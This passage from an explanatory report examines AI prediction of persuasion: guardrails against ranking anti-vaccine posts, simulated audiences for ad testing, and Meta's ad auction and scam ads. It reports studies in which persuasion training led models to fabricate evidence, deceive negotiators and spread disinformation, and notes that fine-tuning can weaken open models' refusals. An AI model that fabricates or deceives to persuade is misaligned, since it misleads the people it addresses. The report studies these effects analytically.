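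Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the developer first, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn about it. Here there was no single bug to fix, because a model predicts reactions to anti-vaccine posts using the same general knowledge it uses for pro-vaccine ones. A developer can try to detect harmful requests or train the model to refuse them, but removing the ability to make these predictions would be hard without damaging legitimate uses.

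The requests are hard to detect because none of them has to mention ranking. In the published method, each request covers one imaginary person, one message and one survey question, and the user compares the messages outside the model. A public health researcher's requests would look much the same. A developer would therefore have to refuse almost any question about how people respond to an anti-vaccine post, or monitor whole accounts for signs of repeated testing.

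An exemption for moderators and researchers requires a developer to judge the person making a request instead of the request itself. A large platform could easily prove that it needs access. It is less clear how a developer should treat a volunteer moderator, a local newspaper that wants to know which rumor to correct first, or a political consultant who claims to be studying misinformation. Developers' existing usage policies also depend on a user's purpose, which a model cannot determine from the text of a post.

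Allen and colleagues found that unflagged stories did most of the harm, which creates a further difficulty for the proposed guardrail. If it covered only false claims, a propagandist could still have ranked accurate stories about rare deaths and promoted the one most likely to frighten people. If it covered every story that might discourage vaccination, it would also restrict journalists, drug-safety researchers and officials who have to explain a real side effect. The proposal works best for clearly false messages, which accounted for a small part of the damage on Facebook.

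### Models that anyone can download

Even an effective guardrail would cover only models that a company runs on its own computers. In the *Nature* version, predictions from prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also correlated strongly with the experimental results. Someone who runs such a model privately can ignore its usage policy, and no company sees the requests. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, similarly points out that developers of open models often rely on licenses or policies they cannot enforce.

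Training an open model to refuse harmful requests can still make it less convenient to misuse, because downloaded copies include that training. But users can train their copy further, which can weaken its refusals or improve its predictions. Researchers trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on responses from 210 past experiments, and its predictions came 26% closer to people's actual answers in studies not used in the training.

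Second-order guardrails could therefore stop casual users and people who depend on the best hosted models, but not a well-organized group that runs its own model. How much they protect depends on how much better hosted models are at this task than open ones. If open models predict about as accurately, as the *Nature* version found, the guardrail mainly inconveniences a propagandist.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also put a predictor online, a public demonstration linked from their project page that forecasts the effects of experiments on American adults. It uses GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 to save money. Researchers without programming skills can use it to try out a study cheaply. But the demonstration is open to anyone, so it can't be reserved for people with a good reason, which is the difficulty with the exemption.

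### Refusing to persuade and refusing to rank

Published safeguard tests mostly examine whether models will write or argue for harmful claims. Few test whether current models would refuse to rank anti-vaccine posts, and the models' behavior on related tasks varies widely.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Several leading models promoted conspiracy theories effectively, and the truth had no consistent advantage. However, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, which shows that a developer can make a powerful model refuse to persuade people of falsehoods, at least in that experiment's conditions.

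Costello and colleagues also found that telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would not stop a model from predicting for a propagandist which of 20 lies will work best, because a correct prediction contains no false statement.

There is also evidence that a refusal in one setting does not carry over to another. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated user on topics such as conspiracies, incitement and radicalization. Many open and closed models did, even on subjects where they always refused direct requests for help. A model's refusal to write an anti-vaccine post therefore does not show that it would refuse to score one. Testing this directly would take little work, since it requires only a set of known posts and requests to compare them,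 and would show whether any developer has adopted the guardrail.

### Using the predictions to limit harm

A platform could use the same predictions to decide which posts to review. In MIT Sloan's 2024 announcement of the Facebook study, David Rand suggests that platforms could use the method to quantify the harm their content does. Jennifer Allen argues that moderators' focus on the most blatant falsehoods may be a poor way to find the content that does the most damage overall.

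Moderation needs a more accurate predictor than propaganda does. A propagandist needs only one effective post and can ignore the predictor's mistakes on the rest, while a moderator has to find most of the harmful posts without sending reviewers too many harmless ones. Suppose a platform uses a predictor with r = 0.49 and sends human reviewers the tenth of posts it rates most harmful. If scores and effects are jointly normal, about 32% of those posts would actually be in the most harmful tenth, compared with 10% if the platform chose at random. Reviewers would not see the other 68% of the posts that are actually in the most harmful tenth.

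The platform has an advantage over a propagandist, who can't know in advance which post will reach 50 million people. The platform knows how many people see each post, and that number varies much more than persuasiveness does. It could check the most-viewed vaccine stories first and use the predictor to choose among them. In early 2021, even a mediocre predictor applied to those stories would have brought the *Chicago Tribune* report to a moderator's attention.

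It is less obvious what the moderator should do next, because a predictor that estimates how much a story changes people's intentions can't determine whether changing them is wrong. Removing an accurate report from a mainstream newspaper would suppress legitimate news, and the death of a healthy doctor after a vaccination deserved investigation. The platform could instead add information about how rare such deaths are and whether the vaccine caused them. Showing the story to fewer people without telling anyone would also reduce its effect, but the platform would be limiting true information because it might lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

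Other tools look for early signs of harm across many posts. Ding, Carik and colleagues (*Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models*, 2024) used a language model to extract short cause-and-effect claims from Reddit discussions that opposed COVID-19 health measures. They then compared the volume of these claims with national trends in vaccination and hospital admissions. Such a system could warn a health agency that a particular argument is spreading, without scoring individual posts. But an association is weak evidence of cause here, because a new wave of infections can increase both online argument and hospital admissions.

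In *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021), teams built detectors to find 22 persuasion techniques, such as smears, loaded language and appeals to fear, in 950 memes. Some techniques appear only when the words and picture are read together, so this work covers a kind of post that the study of Facebook links left out.

These detectors use labels similar to those in Kumar and colleagues' advertising dataset, which record how a message tries to persuade but not whether it succeeds. A moderator could use the detectors to find memes that rely on fear, then have people check the claims. Using them to remove posts automatically would be a mistake, because a health agency's truthful warning about measles may appeal to fear as strongly as a false warning about the vaccine.

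## Simulated customers and voters: ad testing and the rise of deception in training

Online shops often choose between two designs with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random group of visitors and compares the results. A test can take weeks, and the shop may lose sales from visitors who see the weaker version. Several companies and research groups now try the test on a simulated audience first, much as researchers used GPT-4's simulated respondents to rank anti-vaccine posts. Developers can also use feedback from a simulated audience to train a model to write advertisements. In experiments, that training often made models less truthful, although nobody had asked them to deceive.

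### A/B tests without visitors

*AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system that copies the design of a live test. The user supplies two working versions of a web page, the expected mix of visitors, and a task for them to do. A language model writes personas to fit that mix. The system divides them between the two versions, checks that the groups are similar, and records what agents playing those personas do on the page.

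In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) instead showed every persona images of both versions and asked it to score each version from 1 to 10. The Amazon researchers built 935 personas from anonymized records of shoppers' behavior and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play them. They compared the scores with the results of 40 past tests, half of which measured click-through rate and half subscriptions. The personas picked the better version in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. Without a persona, the same model was right in 45% of the click tests and 65% of the subscription tests. On clicks, it did no better than chance, like the GPT and Gemini models that compared JD.com's images.

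These percentages represent 15 and 16 correct answers out of 20, so the true accuracy on click tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Benomar and colleagues also left out past tests with unclear results, which are the hardest to predict, and they chose the best of four question formats using the same 40 tests. When personas saw only one version at a time, accuracy fell to 40–45%. With the best format, Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model from the same developer, was right on 60% of the 40 tests, compared with 78% for Sonnet.

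*SimGym* (2026) reports similar accuracy for agents that can see the pages of an online shop. Across 50 shops, the agents were right 77% of the time about whether the rate at which real customers added products to their carts rose or fell. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.55. Agents with a shopping goal but no buyer profile were right only 44% of the time.

### Forecasting the number of clicks

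A simulated audience can pick the more effective version of an advertisement and still produce a very inaccurate forecast of how many people will click. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, showed GPT-5 nano the image and text of a Google advertisement for a jelly product and asked whether a person of a given age, gender, income and parental status would click. They repeated the question 974,423 times, once for each time the real advertisement had appeared in one week. The model predicted 947,516 clicks, but the advertisement had received 3,578.

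The model had treated a click as a sign of liking the product, when most people ignore most advertisements. Telling the model this improved its forecasts, but they were still far too high. Also telling it that younger adults tend to ignore advertisements more than older adults do gave the best results, reducing the average error to 26%.

That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the added sentence describes the pattern in the data. Groups aged 45 and over had click-through rates of 0.61% to 0.68%, and those aged 25 to 34 had rates of 0.17% to 0.20%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their prompts on the same week of data. Guessing a click-through rate of 0.2% for everyone would have given an average error of 37%. The forecast also depended on trivial differences in wording. Replacing "tend to show much stronger" with "exhibit significantly more" in the added sentence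 about younger adults raised the average error from 25 to 35 clicks per group per day.

A simulated audience can overestimate clicks and still rank drafts correctly, but when it clicks on 97% of what it sees, one draft can hardly outscore another. Choi and colleagues tested only one advertisement, so their results don't show whether the method can rank drafts.

### Recognizing a logo without reacting to it

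GPT-4's simulated respondents had already done worse on messages that were not entirely text. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) looked for the reason by repeating six published experiments on visual marketing with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The models passed every check that they had detected the relevant feature, such as a logo's shape or the strength of a color. But no combination of model and input format reproduced more than two of the six effects found in people. People associate round logos with comfort, but in one case a model rated the product with the angular logo as more comfortable.

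Some of these failures may be due to the original experiments, which had between 69 and 220 participants each and might not all replicate. Tsai and Lai therefore treat the experiments as a benchmark rather than absolute truth.

Describing the human result to the models moved their average answers toward it, but the answers still had less than half the spread of human ones. A marketer testing a new design would have no human result to describe. A simulated audience whose members react too much alike may still be useful for identifying the best single advertisement for everyone, but it is a poor guide to which advertisement suits whom. Tsai and Lai conclude that simulated audiences remain unreliable for targeting.

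Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, describe the results of twelve simulated studies for companies as hypotheses to test on people, not as validated predictions. In one study, simulated clients judged two revisions of a contract letter. One revision led by 17 points when the model played personas and trailed by 16 points when it did not, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

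### Predicting who believes false headlines

In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated audiences for social science, including one for belief in misinformation. Their system searches 11,638 published studies to decide which traits a persona needs for a given question. For false headlines, one such trait is a person's tendency to think an answer over before giving it. They then used three language models to simulate 1,000 survey participants who had judged whether headlines were real or fake.

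Personas based only on demographics overestimated people's ability to tell the difference by 15 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. MetaPersona reduced that error to between 3 and 12 points. Its predictions for individuals were still off by 17 to 22 points on average, so it is better at describing a population than at identifying gullible individuals.

The system uses only text, and Ye and colleagues did not test it on advertisements. They warn that realistic simulated audiences could help someone optimize persuasive messages, but the only safeguard they state is that they intend the tool for research and transparent analysis. They also list screening marketing messages as a use, which is the same activity they warn about. Benomar and colleagues' ethics section covers shoppers' privacy but not the misuse of predictions, and Choi and colleagues do not discuss misuse.

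### Training on the audience's favorites

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model that writes the drafts. A developer can also train that model on the winning drafts, so that its later drafts resemble them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this training makes a model less truthful. The title is their term for sacrificing a model's good behavior to gain competitive success.

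El and Zou trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people, who each explained what they thought of both versions and chose one.

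In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would be chosen 50% of the time.

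| Task and model | Choices won after training | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
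| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | -29% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |

Qwen's social media posts provide the clearest evidence of harm. The number containing disinformation rose from about 17 of 1,024 before training to about 49 afterwards. An article reported that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model's post said 80. One sales pitch described a watch as having a silicone case, though the product description didn't mention silicone. "Misinformation" would be a more accurate word for such errors, because nobody intended to deceive.

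### What the headline figures combine

In El and Zou's abstract, only the social media figures all come from one model and one training method. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The abstract also reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The vote gain is for Llama with text feedback, but the other two figures are for Qwen with the simpler method, which gained Qwen only 2.4 points. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%.

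The terms "sales" and "votes" also overstate what was measured, because the simulated people had to choose between two messages and could not decline to buy or vote. The gains are percentage points above an even split.

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two of those rounds Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training with text feedback. The whole increase comes from the remaining round, in which the untrained model happened to score unusually low.

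Only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce, according to a rough calculation that treats the messages before and after training as independent samples. Llama's fall on the same task is borderline. Most of the other changes are individually too small to distinguish from chance, though nearly all of them are increases.

GPT-4o's judgments add more uncertainty. El and Zou compared them with human labels on 20 messages for each kind of harm, and the two mostly agreed. But only ten of each 20 were harmless, too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred. That error rate could account for all the misrepresentation flagged in Qwen's original pitches.

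The trade-off between persuasion and truthfulness was also inconsistent. Training Qwen on sales barely improved its pitches but increased misrepresentation, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income, who again chose the trained models' messages more often. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation stayed level and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. How much less truthful a model becomes therefore depends partly on the audience used to train it.

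### When people judged the pitches

A model trained on simulated people learns their preferences, which may differ from those of real people. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas in a test is like changing the audience, such as by moving the test from New York to Jakarta, if two conditions hold. The method being tested must receive only the overall score, and that score must depend only on what the method submits. Even then, the personas may have different preferences from the people they replace.

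El and Zou therefore asked people to choose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The trained model's pitches won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% they had won with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the improvement in sales pitches carries over to people. El and Zou did not run the same test on campaign statements or social media posts, where the measured harms were more common.

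False claims can explain only a small part of that success. GPT-4o flagged false claims in 2.6% of the pitches written after training. Even if each of those pitches had won every choice instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained with the simulated audience. Likewise, false posts could account for at most 2.4 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media. Unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods, most of the gain came from something else, such as a livelier style.

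As with the altered facts in Adobe's rewritten posts, a company could cause this harm without bad intentions. If it tracked only the win rate, it could not tell that the model had started calling an ordinary shoe waterproof. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election content, but they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### Stronger training and more fabrication

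El and Zou trained fairly lightly, making a single pass over the preferred drafts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects using reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn a higher reward.

The experiment used criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Two small Qwen models acted as prosecutors, and a larger Qwen model acted as a juror that reported the probability of convicting. The prosecutors had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a claim was invented. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's reported probability.

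When the juror started out doubtful, training increased its average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models pressed the juror more directly to change its belief. The trained models also fabricated more when they tried to persuade simulated home buyers and nutrition patients, which they had not been trained to do.

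Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether the evidence supported them. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognizing their inventions, even though the inventions became more obvious. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is error about what the evidence contains. The same Qwen model served as the juror and judged whether claims were fabricated, and no people took part, so the results may partly reflect that model's weaknesses.

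Deception also increased in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where models learned to bargain with each other. Training rewarded each agent for its own gain, with no extra reward for deception, and even included a term that discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behavior.

### Persuading people with more claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar trade-off with human listeners in their large UK experiment, where choosing the most persuasive replies made open models slightly less accurate. Across the whole study, they checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% were accurate.

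Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for just telling it to be persuasive. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate.

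The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations in those conditions contained 22.1 factual claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the researchers detected no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that people respond to a large amount of apparent evidence, and that a model making many specific claims gets more of them wrong.

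Training on successful examples did not always reduce accuracy. The accuracy of open models rose by 4.9 points when they were trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, with no significant change in persuasiveness.

### How a score that ignores truth changes it anyway

The arithmetic of best-of-N selection explains why these results differ so much. Suppose a draft's expected number of false claims rises or falls in a straight line with its score. Let c be the correlation between the two and σ the standard deviation of the number of false claims. Choosing the best of N drafts then changes the expected number of false claims by

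change in false claims = c × σ × m

where m is the same quantity as in the formula for the gain in persuasion. For example, if σ is 1 and c is 0.2, choosing the best of 20 drafts adds 0.37 false claims on average. If c is -0.2, it removes 0.37. If c is zero, selection leaves truthfulness alone. Training on the winners makes the change part of the model, and each new round can add to it.

A positive c can arise in two ways. A falsehood can persuade because of what it claims, as an invented witness might persuade a juror. In the Old Bailey trials, false information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most closely associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief, as were honest strategies such as logical argument. A falsehood can also accompany something else that persuades, as happened in the UK conversations. In Llama's social media posts, c may have been negative.

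Meta has used real clicks to train a model that writes advertisements, but clicks, like simulated choices, don't measure whether an ad is true. Real customers can later return the product or complain about a false claim, though, and training can penalize such claims if the company includes those reactions in the score. El and Zou similarly suggest that people might reject fabrications that a simulated audience cannot recognize.

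### Adding a truth check

The simplest remedy is to reject any draft that fails a check against a trusted source, such as the product's specifications. This reduces persuasiveness only slightly if false drafts are no more persuasive than true ones. If the check rejects 4 of 20 drafts, m falls from 1.87 to 1.77, a loss of about 5% of the gain, and starting with 25 drafts would make up for it. The loss is larger where false drafts are more persuasive, though false posts could account for at most about a third of Qwen's gain on social media.

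During training, a developer can subtract a penalty from the model's score for each false claim. If the penalty is 1 point but the claim adds 2 points for persuasion, the model still gains by making it. A very large penalty can cause a different problem, because the model can avoid mistakes by making fewer specific claims, including true ones that a customer would find useful.

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies on the Old Bailey task. The best compromise combined instructions on acceptable strategies, a little training on honest examples, and a reward penalty for misconduct. With this combination, the small Qwen models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it argue more honestly, so training may need to discourage fabrication as well as teach models to recognize it.

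The checker's mistakes also affect training. El and Zou's judge missed two of the ten misleading sales pitches that human reviewers identified. If a model earns the full reward for any falsehood that passes, training will favor the kinds of falsehood that the checker misses. A developer would need to keep testing the results with people or a different checker, which adds to the cost.

Claims are easiest to check against a short, reliable source. A shoe company knows whether its shoe is waterproof, but an expert may need days to assess a campaign's claim about the effects of an immigration bill. Even a perfect check would miss some harms. The *Chicago Tribune* report on a doctor's death after vaccination was accurate, and an advertisement can shame people about their bodies without stating anything false. Populist rhetoric, the most common harm in El and Zou's results, often contains no checkable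 claim.

A truth check can also put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't use one. El and Zou argue that deceptive messages mostly harm the public, so companies have little reason to give up even a small gain. A company might still use the check to avoid false claims, especially if it faces legal penalties for them. A propagandist has no such reason and can leave the check out.

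## Meta's advertising system: click prediction for honest and fraudulent ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used two kinds of click predictor in its advertising business. One scored draft texts while Meta trained a model to write ads. The other estimates how likely a person is to respond to an ad, and helps determine who sees it. Honest and fraudulent advertisers both benefit from these predictions without having to build a model.

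### Learning to write from past clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate examples of good ad writing. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used clicks to train a better model, AdLlama, which they describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

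Jiang and colleagues started with ads for which advertisers had written several texts and kept everything else the same, including the image and the targeting. They paired texts from the same ad, as in PersuasionBench, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better. They collected about 7 million pairs, using only texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times.

From these pairs they trained a reward model, a predictor whose scores another model learns from. If it gives two texts the scores s₁ and s₂, its estimate of the chance that the first gets the higher click-through rate is

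1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores mean each has a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. The reward model scored the winner higher in about 57% of new pairs, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2 under the assumptions used for JD.com's images.

Some of its apparent mistakes are probably errors in the data. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts that by about 8, so the worse text sometimes gets more clicks. Facebook's delivery system also influenced who saw each text, so part of a difference in clicks may come from the viewers, though Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the text. The same may be true of the personality-matched ads that Eckles and colleagues criticized.

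Next, the language model wrote variations of ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring text more likely. The researchers lowered the scores for long text and for drifting too far from the original model. But after a certain point, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because flaws in the reward model gave such text high scores. The researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human judgments to choose a version from before the text got worse.

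The reward had no term for truthfulness. The same omission made some models less truthful when they were trained on simulated audiences. Jiang and colleagues discuss creativity and following the advertiser's instructions as goals for later versions, but not accuracy.

### A ten-week test

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for earlier click-through rates and other differences, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model, a relative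 difference of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each, compared with 16.8), but did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. Better wording may account for only part of the gain in clicks, because Facebook favors the variations that perform best and had more variations of each ad to choose from.

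For an honest business, two extra clicks per thousand views are worth having, especially if it can't afford a copywriter. The test doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do, since both groups had an AI model. It also doesn't show an increase in sales. Jiang and colleagues say purchases are the real goal but are too rare to train on. They also suggest using the method to rewrite public messages about vaccination, but clicks on anti-vaccine messages would be equally good training data.

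### How an auction finds the person most likely to click

AdLlama's reward model scored texts without any information about the viewer. Meta's auction makes a separate prediction for each person. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the auction runs whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, billions of times a day. The highest bidder does not always win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula as

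total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Jon Loomer (2025) explains that if only bids counted, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate.

Ignoring ad quality, suppose the shoe company bids $1 per click and a fraudulent investment scheme bids 60 cents. Meta's system predicts that Ana has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe ad and a 0.5% chance of clicking on the scheme's ad. The shoe ad is worth 1 cent and the scheme's ad 0.3 cents, so Ana sees the shoe ad. Ben has recently clicked on several get-rich-quick ads, so the system predicts a 3% chance that he will click on the scheme's ad. For him, that ad is worth 1.8 cents and beats the shoe ad despite the lower bid, without the fraudster needing to know anything about him.

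### Fraudulent ads in the same auction

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The reporting, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, later won a Pulitzer Prize. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which had clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. The $16 billion figure is larger partly because it also covers ads for illegal gambling and banned medical products.

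Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If these probabilities are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudulent, and all 100 could keep advertising. The high threshold protects the ten or so honest businesses in that group, but the documents also describe a financial motive. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

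According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to each user's interests. Reuters gives no figure for how many more. Some people may click out of curiosity and never send money, but frequent clickers are probably easier to defraud than people who scroll past. Click prediction can therefore direct fraud toward the most susceptible people without anyone at Meta intending it.

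Outside research also suggests that ad delivery affects who sees such ads. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) found that older members of a panel of Facebook users saw more clickbait and scam ads. Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ads, but only among ads that advertisers had barely targeted, which suggests that the difference came from Facebook's delivery. The panel was limited, and the result does not show that click prediction caused the difference.

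Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. However, the formula suggests that if the penalty is the same for every viewer, a fraudulent ad reaches fewer people but still reaches those most likely to click. If Meta halves the value of the fraudulent scheme's bid, the scheme's ad is worth only 0.9 cents for Ben, who now sees the shoe ad. For someone with a 4% chance of clicking, it is still worth 1.2 cents and wins.

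Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages.

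### An AI copywriter for a scam

For one article in the series, Horwitz tested whether Meta would run an obviously dubious ad asking people if they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ tool used AI to suggest ten variants with new pictures and text. One promised "steady weekly income with our proven system", a claim Horwitz had not made. Meta suggested running all ten and directing the money to those that performed best, but Horwitz declined. The ad appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users.

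If a real fraudster had accepted, Meta would have written the drafts, tested them on users and chosen the winners. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company would be able to make and test 4,000 versions of an ad. In the formula r × τ × m, m is about 3.6 for 4,000 drafts, nearly twice its value for 20. The gain would grow less than m does, because each version would get fewer views, making its measured click-through rate less reliable. Some dubious advertisers already work on this scale. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

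### Why political lies may not spread the same way

Scams are unusually well suited to this kind of delivery because a scammer needs so few victims. Meta's estimates of $7 billion a year and 15 billion ads a day imply a price of about $1.30 per thousand views. At that price, a scammer who takes $1,300 from each victim breaks even with one victim per million views, and click prediction makes that victim easier to find.

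A propagandist who wants to change an election result usually has to influence many people, so one convert per million views would be too few. Clicks are also a poor measure of persuasion, and in the experiments on political messages, targeting usually did little to make the messages more persuasive. Meta's scam problem is therefore weak evidence that its auction would make political lies more convincing.

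The comparison is closer when a propagandist wants a small number of people to act, for example by donating or by joining an extremist group. However, since 2018 Meta has required US political advertisers to provide an identity document and a confirmed US address, checks that most other advertisers did not face. A propagandist can avoid these checks by posting without paying, but then can't use the ad auction.

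### Identity checks that moved the ads elsewhere

Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonations by 94%, though the ministry had also introduced its own detection system. In Meta's tests in countries with mandatory verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%.

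But Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. A fraudster who targets several countries still has the same budget when Meta blocks the ads in one of them, and the money goes toward reaching the people most likely to click in the others. According to one Meta document, the harm would move along with the revenue. Staff therefore saw verifying advertisers worldwide as the way to reduce scams rather than relocate them. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers, and decided against it.

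In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said that verification worked best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Meta also reported removing 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. That number can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts each time a user sees an ad, because thousands of people can see a single ad that Meta misses.

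### Courts and regulators

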